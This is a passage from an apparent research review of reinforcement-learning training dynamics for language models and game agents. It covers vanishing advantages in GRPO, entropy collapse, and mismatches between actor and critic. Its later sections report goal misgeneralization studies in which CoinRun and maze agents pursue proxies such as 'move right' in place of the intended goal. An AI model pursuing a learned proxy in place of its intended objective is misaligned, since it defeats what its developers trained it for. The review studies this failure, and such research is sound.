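The largest effect in the table is hard to explain by equal groups alone. Doubling the group size from four to eight can at most double the share of mixed groups, however hard the problems are, but the ordinary method's improvement over the untrained model's score of 25.5 per cent rose from 3 points to 56. Learning may have compounded, since each newly solvable problem produces more mixed groups. Larger groups also gave the model more answers to learn from at each step.

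He, Sun and colleagues report gains, but their training made most of the models worse at GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3 per cent before training, 65.3 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 69.7 per cent after the repaired version. The share of equal groups fell from 28–45 per cent to 11–18 per cent, but this is weak evidence of better learning, because the researchers seem to have counted the groups after adding the imaginary rewards. When only all-correct groups received these rewards, their share fell from 15.2 to 4.2 per cent, although rewarding them should have made them more common.

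None of these repairs removes the softmax effect. Subtracting a constant from the rewards doesn't change the average gradient, so under the fixed reference it is exactly twice the ordinary policy gradient and still shrinks with p(1 − p). When the model solves a problem 99.9 per cent of the time, nearly every answer gets a push of +1, but these pushes almost cancel on average because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. The remainder is mostly noise that favours whichever right answers the model happened to write, so a fixed reference can keep changing a settled model without giving it much information about what to change.

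A model also keeps changing when groups with equal rewards are left in its training batches. Many versions of GRPO add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and Yu and colleagues note that only this penalty guides the update in steps with equal rewards. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, drop these groups from the batch because the remaining loss terms would otherwise gain relative weight and could make training unstable. At the start of each training stage, they also remove the problems that the model always solved in the previous stage. An actor trained this way is updated on prompts where its rewards still vary, and these updates can change how it handles the problems it has mastered because the weights are shared.

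### Entropy collapse

The share of equal groups measures how uniform the outcomes are. A language model's entropy measures how uncertain its choice of the next token is, averaged over the tokens in its answers. The two can differ, since a model may phrase eight right answers in eight different ways. Any drop in entropy caused by the reward must come from the mixed groups, because equal groups contribute no reward gradient.

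Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, logged the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B during GRPO. It started at about 0.25, fell sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. The curve was almost the same with eight updates per batch as with one. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.25 when one of them has a probability of 93 per cent, so the model was already close to certain about most tokens before GRPO began.

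To find the cause, Xu and colleagues estimated how much each sampled token changes the entropy at its position. For a token with probability π and advantage A, the estimate is

−η · A · (1 − π)² · (log π + H),

where η is the learning rate and H is the entropy at that position. The last factor is positive for tokens that are more likely than the model's typical choice and negative for unlikely ones. Rewarding a likely token therefore lowers the entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. In the first 50 steps the decreases far outweighed the increases, and then the net change approached zero. The formula assumes a separate logit for every token in every context, as in a tabular policy, and the factor (1 − π)² is the same one that made samples of the favoured action nearly powerless in the two-action example. The entropy may thus have stopped falling because the policy had saturated,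 not because the two effects had come into balance.

Xu and colleagues balance increases and decreases in entropy by multiplying the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ, choosing λ in each batch so that the estimated changes cancel. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, λ is 0.5 and both become 1.5. The researchers report that this gave the best results of the methods they compared, on six sets of mathematics problems and with two models. But the rule resists every net fall in entropy, including one that occurs because the model has found a reliably better approach.

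He, Liu and colleagues instead increase the weight of the entropy bonus when entropy falls below a target, because they found that a fixed bonus was very sensitive to its size and to the training data. Runs in which entropy fell faster generally did worse on tests. Reusing each batch for more updates made entropy fall faster, whereas larger batches and groups had only minor effects. Since larger groups greatly reduce the number of equal groups, this supports treating entropy collapse and equal groups as separate problems. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score across three sets of mathematics and programming problems rose from 57.8 to 72.8 per cent, but entropy control was only one part of the recipe that produced this gain.

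Entropy should fall as a model learns which choices are better, so Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, try to distinguish convergence from collapse. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. In tasks this long, an early choice about which lead to follow determines what the agent can find later, so a small loss of variety in individual choices can remove whole lines of search. They used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each attempt with the mean reward of the other attempts at the same question. Like GRPO, RLOO has no critic and gives zero advantages when all the rewards are equal.

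Tang and colleagues define collapse as a sharp drop in entropy while the average task score levels off, over several consecutive checks. When this happens, they return to a checkpoint saved before the drop, raise the entropy bonus, reduce the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and continue training. Returning to the earlier checkpoint avoids having to bring a policy out of saturation, which an entropy bonus does poorly. In their run, they returned to step 20 and trained for another five steps. Entropy eventually recovered, and the model did better on validation questions than the original continuation had.

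The recovery suggests that the model could still learn when the original run stalled. But the evidence comes from a single run, and the researchers changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so we can't tell which helped. The rule for detecting collapse is also broader than the definition behind it. A model that has converged could show falling entropy and a flat score, and the rule would send it back too. The rule doesn't test whether the score could still rise, which became clear here only through continued training.

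These logs support the first step of the conjecture in language models. Entropy can fall to near zero within 50 steps, most groups can have equal rewards, and restoring some variety can restart learning. The logs also show the main exception, where a model can receive no gradient because its outputs, though varied, keep failing.

### PPO with a value head

A value head is an extra output that lets a language model act as a critic by predicting, at every token, the reward the answer will eventually receive. Some PPO systems attach it to the model that writes the answers, and others use a separate model as the critic.

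With a value head, a single answer can have an advantage without being compared with a group. On a prompt that the model solves 99 per cent of the time, an accurate head gives each right answer an advantage of 0.01 and each wrong one −0.99. The signal therefore fades gradually, whereas with a group of eight answers it is exactly zero in 92 per cent of cases. The average signal is the same for both methods. Aphale and Liu write that PPO's baseline partly masks the collapse, which is correct. They say the same of RLOO, but there equal rewards give advantages of exactly zero, as Tang and colleagues note.

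The value head can also locate errors within an answer. Suppose a solution starts with a 50 per cent chance of success and an error in the middle reduces it to 5 per cent. If the head detects the error, it can assign that step an advantage of about −0.45 and the others almost zero, whereas GRPO penalises every token equally. To estimate how often this matters, Yu and colleagues had another language model judge each step of 500 solutions. In the wrong solutions, GRPO penalised all the steps, although 51.5 per cent of them were correct.

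Once the entropy is near zero, the model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt. The value head must learn which prompts the model fails on, which could take a long time with thousands of prompts. If the head predicts 0.6 for a prompt that the model always gets wrong, the actor gets an advantage of about −0.6 for its usual answer, which pushes it away from that answer until the head learns to predict zero. A value head that keeps improving after the policy has settled would remove some of the actor's remaining signal, as the critic did after the reward swap in the two-action example.

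Whether this happens in practice is largely unknown. Wang and colleagues tested PPO with a critic, among other methods, on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. PPO averaged 34.0 per cent over eight mathematics tests, against 34.2 per cent for GRPO and 33.0 per cent for the untrained model. They report nothing about the critic's error, so the result shows only that a learned critic gave no clear benefit in that setting.

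The closest evidence is still *Unlocking the Critic*, in which the critic kept improving while the actor had nearly levelled off. But that actor's final entropy was about the same as the starting entropy of Xu and colleagues' model, before that model's entropy collapsed, so it is still unclear whether a critic keeps improving once the actor is nearly deterministic.

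## Tests of actor and critic outside the training distribution

The main evidence that actor and critic disagree in unfamiliar situations, the fourth step of the conjecture, comes from CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found such a disagreement there, but their critic was no closer to the intended goal than their actor.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. They tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

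An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. To account for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and used that rate as the baseline for complete indifference. Their agents missed the coin less often than the baseline, so the actor may have learned a weak attraction to the coin, as the two-feature actor did when its coin feature was weaker than its wall feature. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same number of levels and steps, also concludes that its agent was following a proxy and not the true reward.

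When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents pursued the coin far more often in the tests, and larger shares helped further. If the agents spent 2 per cent of their steps in such levels, that came to about 4 million steps, the same order of magnitude as the 2 million that sufficed in the maze game with the dish. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level. That agent could collect coins anywhere in a level, even though it had never trained with one on the left.

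Both changes applied from the start of training. Training with them showed that an actor can learn to pursue the coin when the levels reward it for doing so, but not whether an actor that has already settled on running right could still learn this.

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three maze games:

- **Cheese in a corner.** Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions improved the agents' behaviour, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.
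- **Lines and gems.** Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way.
- **Keys and chests.** Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys, and tested with twice as many keys as chests, collected every key before they opened the last chests. Only half of the keys were of any use.

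The persistence of the corner proxy looks like the behaviour of an actor that has stopped learning, but following the proxy also reduced the agents' return very little. With a discount of 0.999 per step, an agent that goes to the corner first and needs ten extra steps to find the cheese loses about 1 per cent of its return.

The researchers also give a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of ability. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule from observations to actions. An agent has the wrong goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation. The researchers checked the test on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed,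 while a path that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

### What the CoinRun critic responds to

In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), which analyzes a different CoinRun agent, describes the critic's output as the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted for the time this takes. The prediction should therefore rise as the agent gets past the hazards and nears the coin.

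Langosco and colleagues found that the critic in CoinRun, like the actor, had learned a proxy for the coin. They collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the value. The wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin, though the maps did not rule out some influence from the coin.

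For the second test, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable. If the actor had the same proxy as the critic, it should stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The critic's value peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. But the agent kept moving right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. The researchers conclude that the actor's proxy was "move right" and the critic's was "move to the wall".

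Neither network represented the intended goal, so inspecting the critic would not have revealed it. The critic's proxy was more specific than the actor's, as in the corridor where the coin never moves, but the extra detail was about the wall. More training on the same levels would not have corrected this, because the wall and the coin predicted reward equally well in all of them.

The wall test gives weaker evidence about the critic than about the actor. The critic had never trained on a view from beyond the wall, so its lower value there may be due to the unfamiliar image rather than to an association between the wall and reward. Images of the end of a level without a coin never occurred in training either, so the same caution applies to them. An accurate critic would predict zero in a level without a coin. A high prediction shows which features the critic relies on, but it doesn't show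 that the critic assigns value to the wall itself.

The actor was not trained in what to do after reaching the wall, because the level ended when it took the coin. An actor that sought walls might still keep moving to the right out of habit, but it should turn back once it has passed the wall, and these agents never did.

The sample is 114 encounters with the wall, not separately trained agents. It implies that the tested behaviour fails less than about 3 per cent of the time, but it is weak evidence of what another training run would produce. The researchers report that the misgeneralized behaviour in their games was consistent across several random seeds, but they do not break down the comparison between actor and critic by seed.

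The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* had a critic that did respond to coins. At one point its prediction jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as if it were a coin. This agent had trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as those of Langosco and colleagues, which would be consistent with a critic that keeps refining its features as training continues. But it also had a smaller network and played an older version of the game, and the false coin appeared beside a wall, where real coins always are. The comparison therefore can't show that longer training caused the difference, or that the critic would value a coin in the middle of a level.

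### Could vanishing advantages explain the mismatch?

Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to inductive biases, but their appendix includes enough detail to consider whether vanishing advantages could have caused it instead.

The actor and critic shared a convolutional network that processed the images, and each had its own layers on top. The critic's updates therefore kept changing most of the features that the actor used, so the actor's image features could not have frozen while the critic's improved. Only the weaker version of the conjecture's third step could apply here, in which the actor's own upper layers stop learning to use the shared features.

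It is also unclear how certain the actor was. The entropy bonus had a strength of 0.01. On flat ground, an agent that stands still for one step instead of running loses about 0.1 per cent of a reward of 10, or 0.01. If these were the only two actions, the bonus would hold the logit gap at 1 and the probability of running at 0.73. At a jump where a mistake is fatal, the difference in reward is up to a thousand times larger, so the actor can become almost certain. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers also normalised the rewards, which changes the scale. They suggest that one CoinRun actor could be near-deterministic at hazards and fairly uncertain on the flat ground between them.

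The researchers reported only curves of the average return during training, not the entropy, the size of the advantages or the critic's error, and they tested the critic only on finished agents. The mismatch could therefore have existed from early in training, as expected if inductive biases caused it, or have grown after the actor settled, as the conjecture predicts.

But the environment favours the simpler explanation. As in the corridor, going right already earned all the reward in training, so the actor had no incentive to change, however strong its advantages.

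### Simple features and random seeds

When a proxy and the intended goal both fit the training data, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the proxy if it is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. "Move right" is a very simple proxy because it doesn't require the agent to recognise anything.

It may not be obvious to a person which features are simple for a network. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced the agent's choice of the yellow gem over the red line, which looks like a preference for colour over shape, to how the game shrank its images for the agent. Shrinking made lines invisible about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze without this difference, which also cut training time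 from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent and let them train over 1,000 agents.

The experiments measured ability and preference separately. Episode length measured ability, since a trained agent reached an object in 4 steps on average and a random agent took 96. The measure of preference was how often the agent reached each object first. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so reaching an object first 80 per cent of the time counts as a full preference for it.

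The first experiment used 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line, differing only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow consists of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and the seed influences which one it uses. An agent that relies on green will go to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape.

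To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the background textures with black and trained another 100 agents. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The channel therefore accounts for much but not all of the behaviour. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one, a competent agent, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

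These results make a test on one agent hard to interpret. An actor and critic could differ in one run because of random initialisation and agree in the next. If a behaviour appears in 1 run out of 500, a researcher needs about 350 runs for a 50% chance of seeing it at least once. The sequential-training study used one seed for each pipeline, so its results could also depend on initialisation.

The seed's influence is consistent with the conjecture, because an early feature would persist if an agent happened to find the green channel first and then never learned to use the red one. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested only finished agents, whose choice of channel could have changed several times during training, and they did not examine the critics.

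### How to measure disagreement

The permeable wall worked as a test because the researchers already knew of a place where the two proxies would diverge. A general measure has to compare actor and critic in any state. The actor outputs action probabilities and the critic outputs state values, so the first step is to make them comparable.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed a method for AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. They try each legal move, ask the value function to evaluate the resulting position, and put these values through a softmax. This gives the policy that the critic would recommend, π_v. They then calculate its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the actual policy π_p:

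D(π_p ‖ π_v) = Σ_a π_p(a) · log(π_p(a) / π_v(a)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ. It has a serious drawback for near-deterministic actors, because it also rises when the actor merely becomes more certain. In the corridor with the coin at the wall, the critic's values for the cells on either side of cell 4 are 0.73 and 0.9. A softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.46 for left and 0.54 for right. The table gives the divergence for an actor that favours going right, first with these values and then with the two values swapped, so that the critic favours left:

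| Actor's probability of going right | Critic also favours right | Critic favours left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

An actor that gives its top move a probability of 0.999 and agrees with the critic about the best move has a higher divergence than an actor that gives its top move 0.9 and disagrees. The measured divergence would therefore grow as the actor became more deterministic, even if the actor and critic each kept the same best move throughout training. This growth would look like confirmation of the conjecture.

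Comparing rankings avoids this problem:

1. Copy the environment at a test state and try each available action once.
2. Score each action by r + γV(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the action ends the episode, the second term is zero. Without the reward, the step that collects the coin in the corridor would rank last, because no value remains after it.
3. Check whether the action with the highest score is also the one the actor prefers. Actions with the same effect should count as one. In the maze game, 11 of the 15 actions do nothing, so an actor can spread its probability over them and seem undecided.
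4. Count the mismatches in ordinary training levels as well as in the changed ones. Only the increase between the two can be put down to the change.

Ranking states by the critic's predictions is unreliable when their true values differ only slightly. In CoinRun, one wasted step changes a correct prediction by about 0.1 per cent, while the false coin in *Understanding RL Vision* changed the critic's prediction by 3 percentage points. A ranking of neighbouring states would therefore mostly reflect the critic's errors. Researchers can compare states that are many steps apart, or average the same comparison over many levels, as Langosco and colleagues did with their 950 images.

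A mismatch between actor and critic does not show which network is wrong. To find out, researchers need the true value of each action, which they can estimate by running the current policy many times from the resulting state. *VinePPO* (2024) did this for language models trained on reasoning problems, using 256 continuations for each step of a solution. The paper tested whether PPO's critic could pick out the best of five possible next steps. The critic stayed close to chance for most of training and improved only slightly. Its errors were larger in the later steps of a solution, and the researchers suspect this is because early steps resemble the training data more closely. If such a critic disagreed with its actor, the most likely explanation would be that the critic can't rank actions, even in familiar situations.

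Critics also differ in how accurate they are on unfamiliar inputs. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a standard critic with a generative one on problems increasingly unlike their training data. The generative critic's squared error was modestly smaller than the standard critic's on the training data and less than half as large on harder competition problems. Even with the same actor, then, the amount of disagreement between actor and critic outside the training distribution can depend on the critic's design.

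Agreement between actor and critic can also mislead. Suppose the coin is in cell 2 and the actor almost always goes right. An accurate on-policy critic gives cells 3 and 5 values close to zero, because this actor would earn almost nothing from either. Neither network's output favors moving toward the coin, and the ranking would show no clear conflict. The method finds differences between actor and critic, but finding out whether either has the intended goal requires placing the goal somewhere new and watching the agent.

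### Disagreement without vanishing advantages

In AlphaZero, the policy and value outputs share most of a network, but neither is trained with advantages. A search procedure looks ahead from each position. The policy learns to match how often the search tried each move, and the value function learns to predict the result of the game. The policy's error signal resembles that of the cross-entropy update, which stays large when the policy is confidently wrong.

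Grupen and colleagues still found many conflicts between the policy and the value function. They checked every legal position in Tic-Tac-Toe, where the correct result is known. The trained program played perfectly, but in some positions its policy chose a winning move while its value function confidently predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. In these conflicts the actor was right and the critic wrong, but the conjecture would lead us to expect the reverse from a critic that had kept improving.

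They then looked for such positions in larger games by forcing the program to play the move it considered least likely. In 100,000 games of each, they found 10,241 late positions in a larger version of Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 in Connect Four where the value function was badly wrong. The average squared errors were 2.63 and 2.36, out of a possible 4. These positions were selected for their errors, so the averages don't show how common the errors are in ordinary play.

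The KL divergence can be high even when the policy and the value function are both correct. When Grupen and colleagues trained a version of the program from random starting positions, so that its training covered the whole game, its value errors almost disappeared but the divergence remained high. They conclude that an accurate value function can still be inconsistent with the policy. But all nine opening moves in Tic-Tac-Toe lead to a draw under perfect play, so the policy derived from a perfect value function gives each one probability 1/9. A policy that always opens in the centre then has a divergence of ln 9, or about 2.2, without making any mistake.

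The closest match to the pattern in the conjecture, a well-informed critic paired with a worse actor, comes from chess. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the policy at each of the 15 layers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero. They found puzzles that the intermediate layers solved but the final output got wrong, usually by replacing a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move that the policy chose.

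Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because the value output evaluates the board after the move has been made, one move later than the policy does. The test also included only puzzles where the policy could find the rest of the solution once the first move had been played, and a network that can do this probably also evaluates the resulting position as winning. Steering the network's internal activity away from its preference for safe play recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. The layers that the policy used therefore contained the knowledge needed to solve many of these puzzles, but a general preference learned from ordinary positions overrode it. Vanishing advantages can't be the cause, because this policy wasn't trained on advantages.

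A similar gap appears in language models that have had no training on the task at hand. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, had three models navigate a small grid and shop on a simulated website. They fitted a linear probe, a simple function that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict which of the available actions was better. They then compared the probe's choice with the model's:

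| Task | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3% of states | 0.1–1.8% |
| Web shopping | 39.8–43.9% | 8.3–12.7% |

Unlike a critic, the probe did not train alongside the model. In the grid, the researchers fitted it to the length of the shortest path on the part of the map the model had seen, a correct answer that the model never received. A probe can also extract information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the probe's direction, the model's choices changed little and inconsistently. A different direction, learned from how the activity naturally varies between better and worse actions, had more effect. A controller that combined this direction with the probe raised the largest model's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

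Most of these failures also reflect a lack of ability. The models reached the goal in only 13 to 58 per cent of the grids and often went back and forth between the same cells, whereas the CoinRun agents were competent but headed for the wrong place.
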